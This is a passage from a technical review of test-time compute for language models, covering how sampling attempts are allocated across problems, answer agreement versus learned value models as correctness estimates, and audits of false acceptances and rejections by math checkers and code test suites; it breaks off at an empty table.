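Whether a problem set is too hard for IAS depends on the budget as well as the pass rate. In the replay, IAS captured at least half of the gain when the average number of attempts times the mean pass rate was 4 or more, and at most 13% when this product was 1.5 or less. None of the tested sets fell in between. The product is above 4 in most of Park and colleagues' trials. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, for example, 41 samples at a pass rate of 23% give a product of 9. The same generator on AIME has a product of 0.3, well inside the range where IAS failed. The replay therefore doesn't contradict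 their MATH500 results, but it suggests that IAS would perform badly with weak generators, hard problem sets or small budgets.

The study also replaced the true pass rates with estimates from a similar model's results on the same problems. With these estimates, giving each attempt to the problem where it would add the most gained 3.3 to 6.6 points on MATH for the Pythia models and 2.6 points on CodeContests for Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3-70B on CodeContests, the change ranged from −1.1 to +0.1 points. IAS gained about zero with the same estimates.

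### Choosing the next problem when a checker is available

With a checker, a system doesn't have to fix its budgets in advance. It can make one attempt at a time and move on to another problem as soon as one passes. Each failure also lowers the estimated chance of success. In the earlier example, where a problem has a success probability of either 0 or 0.5, seven failures in a row leave less than a 1% chance that the problem is solvable.

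The natural baseline is round-robin, which samples each unsolved problem in turn. If nothing distinguishes the problems in advance, this is the best policy, because the problem with the fewest failures always has the highest estimated chance of success. Improving on it requires information about individual problems.

*Give Up to Get More* took that information from the past results of a related model on the same problems. It sorted the problems into fifths by the related model's pass rate. Each problem's prior was the distribution of the target model's pass rates on other problems in the same fifth. It then applied Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among uncertain options. The method draws a success probability for each unsolved problem from that problem's current distribution and attempts the problem with the highest draw. After a failure, it uses Bayes' rule to shift that problem's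 distribution toward lower probabilities.

The table shows how the share of problems solved differs from round-robin when all problems start with the same prior and when the prior comes from past results. MiniF2F is a set of formal proof problems.

| Problems and generator | Attempts per problem | Solved by round-robin | Same prior (points) | Past results (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 14.1% | −0.2 | +12.5 |
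| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 16 | 18.6% | +0.3 | +13.8 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 4 | 23.4% | +0.1 | +6.3 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 5.5% | −0.1 | +4.0 |
| MiniF2F, Llama-3-8B | 16 | 40.0% | +0.2 | +2.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 64 | 90.3% | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Using past results as a prior nearly doubled the share of problems that Pythia-1.4B solved. Two other standard policies gave similar gains on the hard sets, so the prior mattered much more than the policy. A sequential version of IAS, which samples each problem until an attempt passes or the number of attempts reaches a maximum that rises with difficulty, never beat round-robin and lost 4.4 points on MiniF2F.

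To find out how good the prior must be, the study added noise to the past results and rebuilt the prior each time. It measured quality by rank correlation, which is 1 if the prior orders the problems exactly by difficulty and about 0 if the order is random. For Pythia-1.4B, Thompson sampling's gain over round-robin fell from 12.2 points at a correlation of 0.93 to 4.2 at 0.67 and 0.6 at 0.42. At 0.29, it did 0.8 points worse than round-robin.

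The study rebuilt the prior by refitting each noisy version to actual pass rates, so each version should have stayed roughly calibrated even as it became less able to tell problems apart. The gain was therefore lost because the noise removed information, and recalibration wouldn't have restored it.

Sources of information that took less compute were mostly too weak to help much. Gemini and Claude rated each problem's difficulty from its text, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.81 with Llama-3-70B's pass rates but only 0.36 to 0.40 with those of the Pythia models. Using these ratings as priors for the Pythia models at 16 attempts per problem changed the result by −0.1 to +1.7 points. Drawing 16 fresh samples from a smaller model took more compute than the gain justified. The study didn't test a process reward model refitted on the target generator's rollouts, which might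 do better because its training data would include that generator's failures.

A high rank correlation isn't always enough either. In a test with new samples from Qwen2.5 models, a prior with a correlation of 0.77 lowered the share of problems solved by the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 1.6 percentage points at four attempts per problem and 4.2 points at 16. Round-robin already solved 86% to 91% of these problems, and the prior directed attempts away from the few hard ones that remained. Mixing this prior with the common prior, in proportions chosen on separate problems, reduced the losses to 0.5 points or less.

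### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

A problem also leaves the pool when the checker accepts a wrong answer. The next table shows the percentage-point gain from Thompson sampling with past results at different false acceptance rates, with an average of 16 attempts per problem.

| Problems and generator | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | +11.1 | +10.1 | +6.7 | +0.6 |
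| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | +11.7 | +8.8 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | +3.4 | +3.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | +3.3 | +2.7 | +1.9 | +0.3 |

If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, 16 attempts at a hopeless problem produce at least one false acceptance 56% of the time. Round-robin then stops sampling most hopeless problems, even without a prior, because the checker has accepted wrong answers to them. The freed attempts go to solvable problems, so choosing problems well no longer has an advantage over round-robin.

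A simple calculation predicts when this happens. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate α and rejects correct ones at rate β, it accepts an attempt with probability

a = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α,

and a problem takes 1/a attempts on average to leave the pool. Once the budget per problem reaches the average of 1/a over all problems, every policy empties the pool and the order no longer matters. For Pythia-1.4B with 16 attempts per problem and no false rejections, this happens at a false acceptance rate of about 5.5%.

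False rejections do much less harm. With 20% of correct answers rejected, the gains were either larger than the original ones or within 0.2 points of them. A problem whose answer is rejected stays in the pool, so the system can try it again.

The study also replaced the checker with learned scorers, using Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 problems that it solves less than 30% of the time. With a perfect checker and two attempts per problem, round-robin solved 25.6% and Thompson sampling added 2.5 points. With a Qwen process reward model and a threshold set to accept 1% of wrong answers, round-robin solved only 3.5% and Thompson sampling added 1.1 points. The threshold also rejected about 85% of correct answers. On hard questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, no policy in the replay solved more than about 1% with any of the learned scorers.

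### The limits of replayed samples

Replaying stored samples tests every policy on the same solutions, so differences between policies don't come from differences in what the model generated. It also makes thousands of comparisons practical. For separate attempts with the same model, prompt and temperature, drawing from a large pool of stored samples is a good substitute for running the model again.

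A replay can't include attempts that learn from earlier failures. A coding agent that reads a test's error message before retrying may become more likely to succeed, but the replay assumes a constant success probability. Attempts can also share information in other ways, and each failure would then mean something different from what the model assumes.

The replayed policies also need the whole set of problems in advance, and the most successful ones need a related model's results on those same problems. Developers have both when they rerun a benchmark or revisit training problems, but a system that answers new questions as users send them has neither. It must rely on a score for the problem's text, as IAS does.

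Correct solutions were shorter than wrong ones, so the gains held or grew when the study weighted attempts by length. The study didn't measure delay, which may matter because a policy that waits for each verdict can't run all its attempts at once.

Most of the stored samples come from older open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The gains could be much larger or smaller for current reasoning models, which make longer attempts and have much higher pass rates on the same problems. *Give Up to Get More* proposes testing this directly by running a frontier reasoning model on a benchmark that developers use repeatedly, with the previous release's results as the prior.

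## Answer agreement compared with learned value models

A system can estimate whether its answer to a new question is correct by sampling several solutions and measuring the share that reach the most common final answer. This share, called the agreement frequency, requires no training or graded examples, and in several comparisons it predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence. It fails when the model repeats the same mistake across samples. Ding found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a hard science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

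### What agreement estimates

Let q(a) be the probability that one sampled solution ends in answer a. Agreement estimates the largest of these probabilities, which measures how concentrated the generator's answers are. The success probability is q(a) for the correct answer, so it equals the largest probability only if the most common answer is correct.

Suppose a generator writes 20 solutions to Beth's cookie problem, where the correct answer is 6. A solution that counts one dozen cookies per batch instead of two gives 3.

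| Samples | Answer 6 | Answer 3 | Answer 12 | Agreement | Share that pass | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most are correct | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Passes |
| Most share a mistake | 4 | 14 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Fails |

Agreement is 0.70 in both rows, and more samples would not separate them. With 2,000 samples it would still be about 0.70 in each.

Agreement is the share of many sampled answers that match the most common one. An agreement of 0.70 is calibrated if the most common answer is correct on 70% of the problems with that agreement. Agreement would be calibrated if the generator produced each answer as often as that answer turned out to be right, but sampling doesn't ensure this. For example, lowering the temperature could change the probabilities of two answers from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.84 and 0.16, which would raise agreement without changing the most common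 answer.

An answer's share among 20 samples is also a noisy estimate. At a true share of 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10, and the 95% interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 0.48 to 0.85. Halving the standard error takes 80 samples. The largest share is biased upward because it is a maximum. If two answers each have probability 0.5, the larger share among 20 samples averages 0.59.

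The result also depends on which answers count as the same. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) requires answers to be numerically equal after accounting for units, so 1.5 metres would match 150 centimetres. A stricter rule would count these as different answers and lower the agreement.

### Comparisons with a model's other signals

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, by Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), is the main early study. They drew 40 samples per question on nine reasoning datasets, four of them mathematical. They compared answer agreement against token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right. They also tested the leading answer's share of the samples minus the runner-up's, which is 0.50 in both rows of the cookie example. The table shows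 Brier scores.

| Model | Agreement | Lead over runner-up | Best other signal tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.324 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.384 |

Agreement beat the other signals in every row, although token probabilities were the only alternative tested on the last three models. The top answer's lead over the runner-up is never higher than agreement, so it crudely corrects for overconfidence, even though it doesn't estimate any probability of success. This may be why it did slightly better on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains the difference between models, but they had no matched pair of models to test this.

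Most of the improvement came from the first few samples, and Brier scores levelled off after 15 to 20. At a true share of 0.7, sampling noise adds about 0.04 to the Brier score with five samples and 0.01 with 20, so taking more than 20 can lower the score by only about another 0.01.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result with open models. Agreement had the best Brier score and about twice the resolution of stated confidence, but used about ten times as much inference compute. The extra compute matters for a system that would otherwise write one solution, but a system that already samples 20 solutions to take a vote can measure agreement without more sampling.

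### Shared mistakes on hard questions

Ding used samples that 53 students had drawn from three sizes of GPT-4.1 for a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The next table gives the GPQA results. Accuracy is the share of questions whose most common answer was right, and the last column is the error rate on questions where agreement was at least 0.8.

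| Model | Mean agreement | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Errors at high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 48% |

In every row, the ECE is within 0.01 of mean agreement minus accuracy, so nearly all the calibration error is overestimation. The Brier scores are also worse than those from always predicting the accuracy, which would be 0.24 to 0.25. The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often, but it was no more accurate than the mini version.

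Agreement still contained some information about correctness. Ding reports rank correlations instead of AUROC, but if few scores are tied, a correlation ρ at accuracy π converts to

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + ρ/√(12π(1 − π)).

On GPQA this gives about 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70 for the mini version with a plain prompt. On AIME it gives 0.74 and 0.85. Ties would make the true values somewhat lower. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong solutions often give different answers, whereas GPQA questions have only three wrong options.

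A correction fitted on graded questions could therefore remove much of the overestimation, but it would still give both rows of the cookie example the same probability. Such shared mistakes seem common. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran them, although a few of these questions may have faulty reference answers.

Asking a second model may not help much either. In a small test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of 46 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Unrelated errors would have produced about five matches on average.

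Some of the agreement came from the position of an option rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of them. Using a different order for each sample can reduce this problem.

The course records didn't include exact model versions. In a rerun on 48 questions with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82), though both were 48% accurate. Claude Opus 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had a mean agreement of 0.94 and was 58% accurate, also on 48 questions. So the pattern isn't limited to older models from one company, but there is little evidence for newer ones.

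### Signals from a single solution

Agreement measures how much the reasoning varies between attempts, which the final answer's token probabilities mostly don't reflect. If a solution reaches 48 by mistake and then writes "48 divided by 16 is", the next token is still almost certain to be 3.

On the grade-school problems from their transfer tests, Ma and colleagues compared signals that require less computation. Two were the signals used in those tests, the answer-token average and P(True). A third averaged token probabilities over the whole solution. The fourth used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, to measure how much the predicted answer tokens change over several passes. The reasoning stays fixed during these passes, unlike when sampling new solutions. The table gives the ECE of each signal before any refitting.

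| Model | Test | Accuracy | Answer tokens | All tokens | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

The average over all tokens may appear so well calibrated on GSM8K mostly by coincidence. If its errors on GSMHard are overestimates, Qwen's mean score there is about 0.95, almost the same as on GSM8K, where its accuracy is 96%. Llama's mean score is then about 0.81 on GSMHard and between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K, although its accuracy differs by 47 points between the two sets. The average therefore barely changes with the difficulty of the problem set.

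Dropout did best on GSMHard, but Ma and colleagues chose its rate for each model and test set using 100 graded examples. On Llama's GSM8K tuning examples, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 increased the ECE from 0.159 to 0.576. A developer could instead use the 100 graded examples to recalibrate a signal that takes less compute. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of P(True) to 0.057 on Llama's GSMHard answers, though it was fitted on a larger set.

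The methods also require different amounts of computation. The model produces token probabilities as it generates the solution, so they require no extra computation. P(True) requires another reading of the question and solution, but appending the query to the original run cut the tokens processed by 88%. Dropout needed about five passes before its estimate settled. Ma and colleagues did not test agreement among sampled answers, so their results don't show whether generating 20 full solutions would have been worth the extra computation.

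### Training a model to predict agreement

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, trained models to predict agreement from a single solution. For each training question, the model writes several solutions and gives its P(True) for each one. The target for an answer is

sum of P(True) over solutions with that answer / sum of P(True) over all solutions.

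If every P(True) is the same, this is the answer's unweighted share of the samples. The training uses no reference answers, and computing the confidence at test time takes about as much compute as ten extra tokens. The table compares P(True) before and after training. The training data included GSM8K but not MathQA.

| Model | Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
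| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.137 | 0.038 | 0.724 | 0.754 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.874 | 0.169 | 0.686 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MathQA | 0.624 | 0.189 | 0.725 | 0.698 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.467 | 0.400 | 0.643 | 0.556 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | MathQA | 0.132 | 0.043 | 0.789 | 0.661 |

ECE fell in all six rows, but AUROC fell in three of them. Qwen's initial ECE of 0.874 on GSM8K, at 89% accuracy, implies an average confidence of about 0.02, so its scores must have been far too low. Much of the improvement there came from a change in the scale of the scores.

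A scorer trained this way has the same weakness as its labels. In the cookie example with a shared mistake, its target for the wrong answer, 3, would be about 0.70. CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, learns from checker verdicts instead. If its target weights the solution's verdict and the problem's pass rate equally, a solution ending in 3 gets (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.10 and one ending in 6 gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60. A scorer trained on verdicts can therefore learn that a tempting answer is usually wrong, which it could never learn from agreement alone.

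### Voting against reward models

Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy with 16 samples per question, both for a plain vote, which returns the most common answer, and for best-of-16 with a reward model. An outcome reward model of the same size scored the Llama generator's samples, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the Qwen generator's.

| Generator | Test | Plain vote | Reward model | Confidence trained on agreement |
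|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA | 81.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Object Counting | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 87.1% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MathQA | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Object Counting | 81.2% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 91.2% | 89.6% | 89.8% |

The reward models did slightly better than a vote on mathematics and worse on object counting and science questions, as expected, since the Qwen scorer was trained for mathematics. The vote results come from a separate experiment, and best-of-16 by confidence differed by up to three points between the two experiments, so only the gaps on Object Counting are large enough to trust.

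These figures measure selection, not calibration, and the test questions are fairly easy. On the harder contest problems described earlier, weighting a vote by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues' value model improved it by 3.5 points, while weighting by the Qwen process reward model hardly helped. The value model was trained on completions from a model the same size as the generator, which may explain part of its advantage.

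A value model can also become outdated when the generator changes, whereas agreement is always measured on the current generator's answers. But the relation between agreement and accuracy can change too, as it differs across the GPT-4.1 models, so a correction fitted to agreement also needs checking after an update.

Whether answer agreement takes less compute than refitting a value model depends on how many questions the system will answer. Park and colleagues' refit used 640,000 rollouts. At 20 samples per question, answer agreement reaches that number after 32,000 questions. It reaches the same number of tokens sooner, because many of the refit's rollouts are short.

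### Programs and unfinished solutions

Two correct programs can look completely different, so measuring agreement on code requires grouping programs by what they do. A system can run every program on the same inputs and group those that produce identical outputs, without needing to know the correct outputs.

For the earlier task of returning the second-largest distinct value in a list, suppose 14 of 20 programs sort the list and take the second element, while six remove duplicates first. On [3, 9, 4], all 20 return 4, so agreement is 1.0. Adding the input [5, 5, 3] lowers agreement to 0.70, because 14 programs incorrectly return 5 and six correctly return 3.

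With too few inputs, the system can therefore put correct and incorrect programs in the same group. Unsuitable inputs can make it put correct programs in different groups. For example, the list [7, 7] has no second-largest distinct value, so one correct program may return nothing while another raises an error. If the problem statement doesn't define that case, the system should leave the input out.

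Agreement also can't score a partial solution unless the generator finishes it several times. Scoring ten points in one solution with 20 completions each takes 200 completions, while a value model can score all ten points in a single pass. A mistake in the partial solution can also raise agreement. If an attempt at Beth's problem already contains the error that eight dozen is 80, most completions may go on to give the same wrong answer, 5, so agreement is high even though the probability of success is low.

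### Combining agreement with scores

A weighted vote is the simplest way to combine agreement with learned scores. In the cookie example, 14 solutions give the wrong answer, 3, and four give the correct answer, 6. If a scorer gives each wrong solution 0.2 and each correct one 0.8, the totals are 2.8 and 3.2, so the correct answer wins. To overturn the majority, the correct solutions need an average score more than 3.5 times that of the wrong ones.

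Huang and colleagues found that weighting votes by confidence gave modest accuracy gains over a plain vote. On MathQA, it raised Llama's accuracy from 81.0% to 83.6%. Weighting by confidence from the original, less calibrated model gave 83.4%, so better calibration accounts for only 0.2 points of the gain. On the other two test sets, the change from a plain vote ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points across the three generators.

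A system can also use agreement to decide when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops at a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same 60% error rate. It predicts which answer would win the full vote, not whether that answer is right.

*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) modifies a rule that stops sampling when enough answers agree, replacing each vote with the solution's stated confidence. The original rule uses a Beta distribution to estimate the chance that the leading answer would stay ahead of the runner-up. With four votes against one, that chance is 0.89. If the four matching solutions each have a stated confidence of 0.5 and the other has 1.0, the totals are 2 and 1 and the chance falls to 0.69, so the system keeps sampling. It would still stop early if several solutions gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

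Ding averaged the ranks of agreement, stated confidence and P(True) into a combined probability and tested it on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone, but its rank correlation with correctness was no higher (0.30 against 0.31). Ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, close to this model's accuracy on GPQA, so the lower ECE may only reflect the scores' average.

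None of these experiments compares the calibration of agreement with that of a value model trained on rollouts. Lyu and colleagues and Ding tested only signals from the generator itself, and Kaiwen Wang and colleagues measured accuracy. A direct test would use the same 20 solutions to each problem and fit

log-odds of a pass = b₀ + b₁ × log-odds of agreement + b₂ × log-odds of the value model's score

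on half of the problems, with shares of 0 and 1 moved slightly inward so that their log-odds are finite. Comparing its Brier score on the other half with refits of each signal alone would show whether the value model recognizes shared mistakes that agreement misses.

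## Audits of the checkers behind the labels

A value model trained on a checker's verdicts can learn that a plausible answer usually fails the check, but not whether the answer is wrong. The checker's errors therefore make the model's scores less accurate when they are read as the chance of being correct rather than the chance of passing. Audits have found that rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites for code err mostly by accepting wrong programs. On hard problems, even a low rate of false acceptance can mean that half of the accepted solutions are wrong.

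### From passing to being correct

Let a be the false acceptance rate, the chance that a wrong solution passes, and b the false rejection rate, the chance that a correct one fails. Correct solutions pass with probability 1 − b and wrong ones with probability a, so the acceptance formula from the sampling replays becomes

Pr(pass) = a + (1 − a − b) × Pr(correct).

Solving for the chance of being correct gives

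Pr(correct) = [Pr(pass) − a] / (1 − a − b).

Suppose 5% of solutions are correct, and the checker passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 9.75% of solutions pass (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975), and about 49% of those are wrong (0.0475 / 0.0975). A scorer that is perfectly calibrated against this checker gives an average score of 0.0975, almost twice the true chance of being correct.

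*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, uses the same formula. The next table applies it to three pairs of error rates from the survey. AceMath-7B-RM is a learned reward model used as a checker.

| Checker | a | b | Pass rate if 5% are correct | Share of those passes that are wrong | Pass rate if 80% are correct | Share of those passes that are wrong |
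|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5% | 0% | 9.8% | 49% | 81% | 1% |
| Rule-based, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 36% | 88% | 74% | 9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 4.9% | 38% | 49% | 1% |

With AceMath-7B-RM and 5% of solutions correct, the pass rate is almost exactly 5%, because about as many wrong solutions pass as correct ones fail. The average score would look right, although more than a third of the passing solutions would be wrong.

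If a and b are the same for every solution and add up to less than 1, a scorer that ranks solutions by their chance of passing also ranks them by their chance of being correct, so only the values need correcting. The correction requires precise error rates where scores are low. For example, a score of 0.0975 becomes 0.08 if a is 0.02, 0.05 if a is 0.05, and 0.02 if a is 0.08.

### Error rates that vary with the problem

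The inversion uses the same values of a and b for every problem, an assumption that can fit badly. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models to judge solutions without a reference answer, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and reasoning. The models recognized correct solutions less often as the problems got harder, but their ability to catch wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker had a false rejection rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

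Suppose half of the problems are hard, with 20% of solutions correct, and half are easy, with 90% correct. To keep the example simple, assume that the checker accepts no wrong solutions. Over both halves together, it rejects 9.4% of correct solutions, and a developer uses that average in the inversion:

| Problems | Truly correct | False rejection rate | Pass rate | Corrected with the average rate |
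|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 49.0% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| Easy | 90% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 98.7% |

The corrected values average 55%, which is right, but they are 9 points too low on hard problems and 9 points too high on easy ones, where the correction made the estimates worse.

The error rates also depend on the generator. Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators make mistakes that are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker caught 68% of wrong solutions from weak generators and 17% from strong ones, so its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. A correction for checker error measured on one generator can therefore be far off for its successor, even with the same checker and problems.

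### Correct answers that math checkers reject

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a solution, standardizes it and compares it with a stored reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested such checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checkers' precision on mathematics was at least 0.99, so at most 1% of accepted answers were wrong. Average recall was between 0.86 and 0.93, so the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that recall fell below 0.6 on a more varied set of questions with less structured answers.

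If a checker has a recall of 0.9, a generator that always answers correctly passes 90% of the time. A value model trained perfectly on the checker's labels would give the generator's answers a value of 0.9, so a system that answers only when the value is above 0.95 would never answer. If the checker accepts almost no wrong answers, the chance of passing is a lower bound on the chance of being correct.

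A checker with high precision on one problem set may have lower precision on another. If half of the answers are correct, a checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.9 accepts about 0.9% of the wrong answers. If it had the same recall and false acceptance rate on a set where only 5% of the answers are correct, 16% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% were correct. This widely repeated figure is easy to mistake for the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker had accepted 60% of all answers, all of them correct, then 15.4% of all answers would be correct but rejected (38.5% of the remaining 40%), and the false rejection rate would be 0.154/0.754, or about 20%.

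Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false rejections without human labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their meaning, such as adding a full stop or changing the notation. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, and the last column excludes them.

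| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison after clean-up | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| String, numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The two settings of the Math-Verify software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures. The checker in the second row made no wrong rejections and fell short only because it crashed or returned no verdict on some answers.

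These percentages aren't false rejection rates for ordinary solutions. About half of the default setting's test cases were whitespace and punctuation changes, and Xin acknowledges that real models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often. The audit also scored each checker only on the answer forms it is meant to handle, so the test cases differed somewhat between checkers.

The results show that a success probability is specific to a particular checker configuration. A scorer trained on labels from one configuration and tested with another may appear badly calibrated even though its ability to judge mathematics hasn't changed. A scorer of finished solutions could also learn to give a lower score to a solution that ends with a full stop, and that lower score would match the original checker's labels.

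The same audit found that the second checker in the table, which allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. The average acceptance rate of 16% for these errors therefore does not apply to any individual problem.

A language model that compares answers with the reference may handle notation better. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested one on 114 constructed MATH-500 cases and found one false acceptance, of an empty answer, and no false rejections. Only 48 of the cases were correct answers, so the false rejection rate could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. Constructed cases also leave out many of the paraphrases and free-form answers that real solutions contain.

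### Wrong programs that test suites accept

A test suite accepts a wrong program when none of its tests exposes the fault. Zhang (2026) studied this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Of the sampled programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones.

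This figure is a share of the programs that passed, so it can't be used as the false acceptance rate *a* in the formula. If 60% of programs passed the original tests and all correct programs were among them, 9.2% of all programs would be false acceptances and another 40% would be wrong programs that failed. The false acceptance rate would then be 9.2/49.2, or about 19%.

Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong. Zhang used written rules with human adjudication to examine all 2,821 such failures in one training experiment, and confirmed that the program was wrong in 47.6% of them. Most of the other failures had causes such as faulty extra tests, inputs that the task doesn't allow, differing conventions or time limits. The confirmed share began at 68.8% and fell as revisions to the rules excused more programs. The confirmed share was 45.4% and 62.8% in two other model families.

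The stricter suite is therefore noisy too. Counting every disagreement as a false acceptance would have roughly doubled the measured number of false acceptances in the main experiment.

Zhang's preregistered main experiment tested whether false acceptances harm the model that learns from them. It trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or only the extra tests as the reward. Both groups of runs used five random seeds and 400 training steps. Reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests. On held-out tasks, however, models trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5.

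This result is reassuring about training at that scale, but it doesn't make the original tests a good source of probabilities. A value model fitted to them would accurately predict their higher pass rate, and so overstate correctness by an amount that depends on the task. In an audit, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged 77 tasks on which some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks.

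Such differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose programs pass the original tests 60% of the time on a flagged task and 50% of the time on an unflagged one. At those average rates, only 32% of programs would also pass the extra tests on the flagged task, compared with 49% on the unflagged one. No correction based on the score alone could put the two tasks in the right order.

Sampling more rollouts doesn't average out false passes either, because a wrong program that passes a fixed test suite passes it every time. If a generator writes that program in 40% of its attempts and never writes a correct one, the pass rate approaches 0.4 as the developer samples more attempts, even though the true success rate is 0.

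Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for software agents, in which a deliberate search found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure is a share of tasks, and the false acceptance rate for an agent's ordinary attempts could be much lower. Proof checkers can establish that a proof supports a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

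### Checkers whose failures are reliable

A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this asymmetry on solutions by Qwen3-4B. They used three incomplete checks, which were the public tests for coding problems, checks of a logic puzzle's format and constraints, and the model's own search for errors in its math solutions, and compared the results with whether the solutions were actually correct.

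| Problem set | Check | Failures that are truly wrong | Passes that are wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
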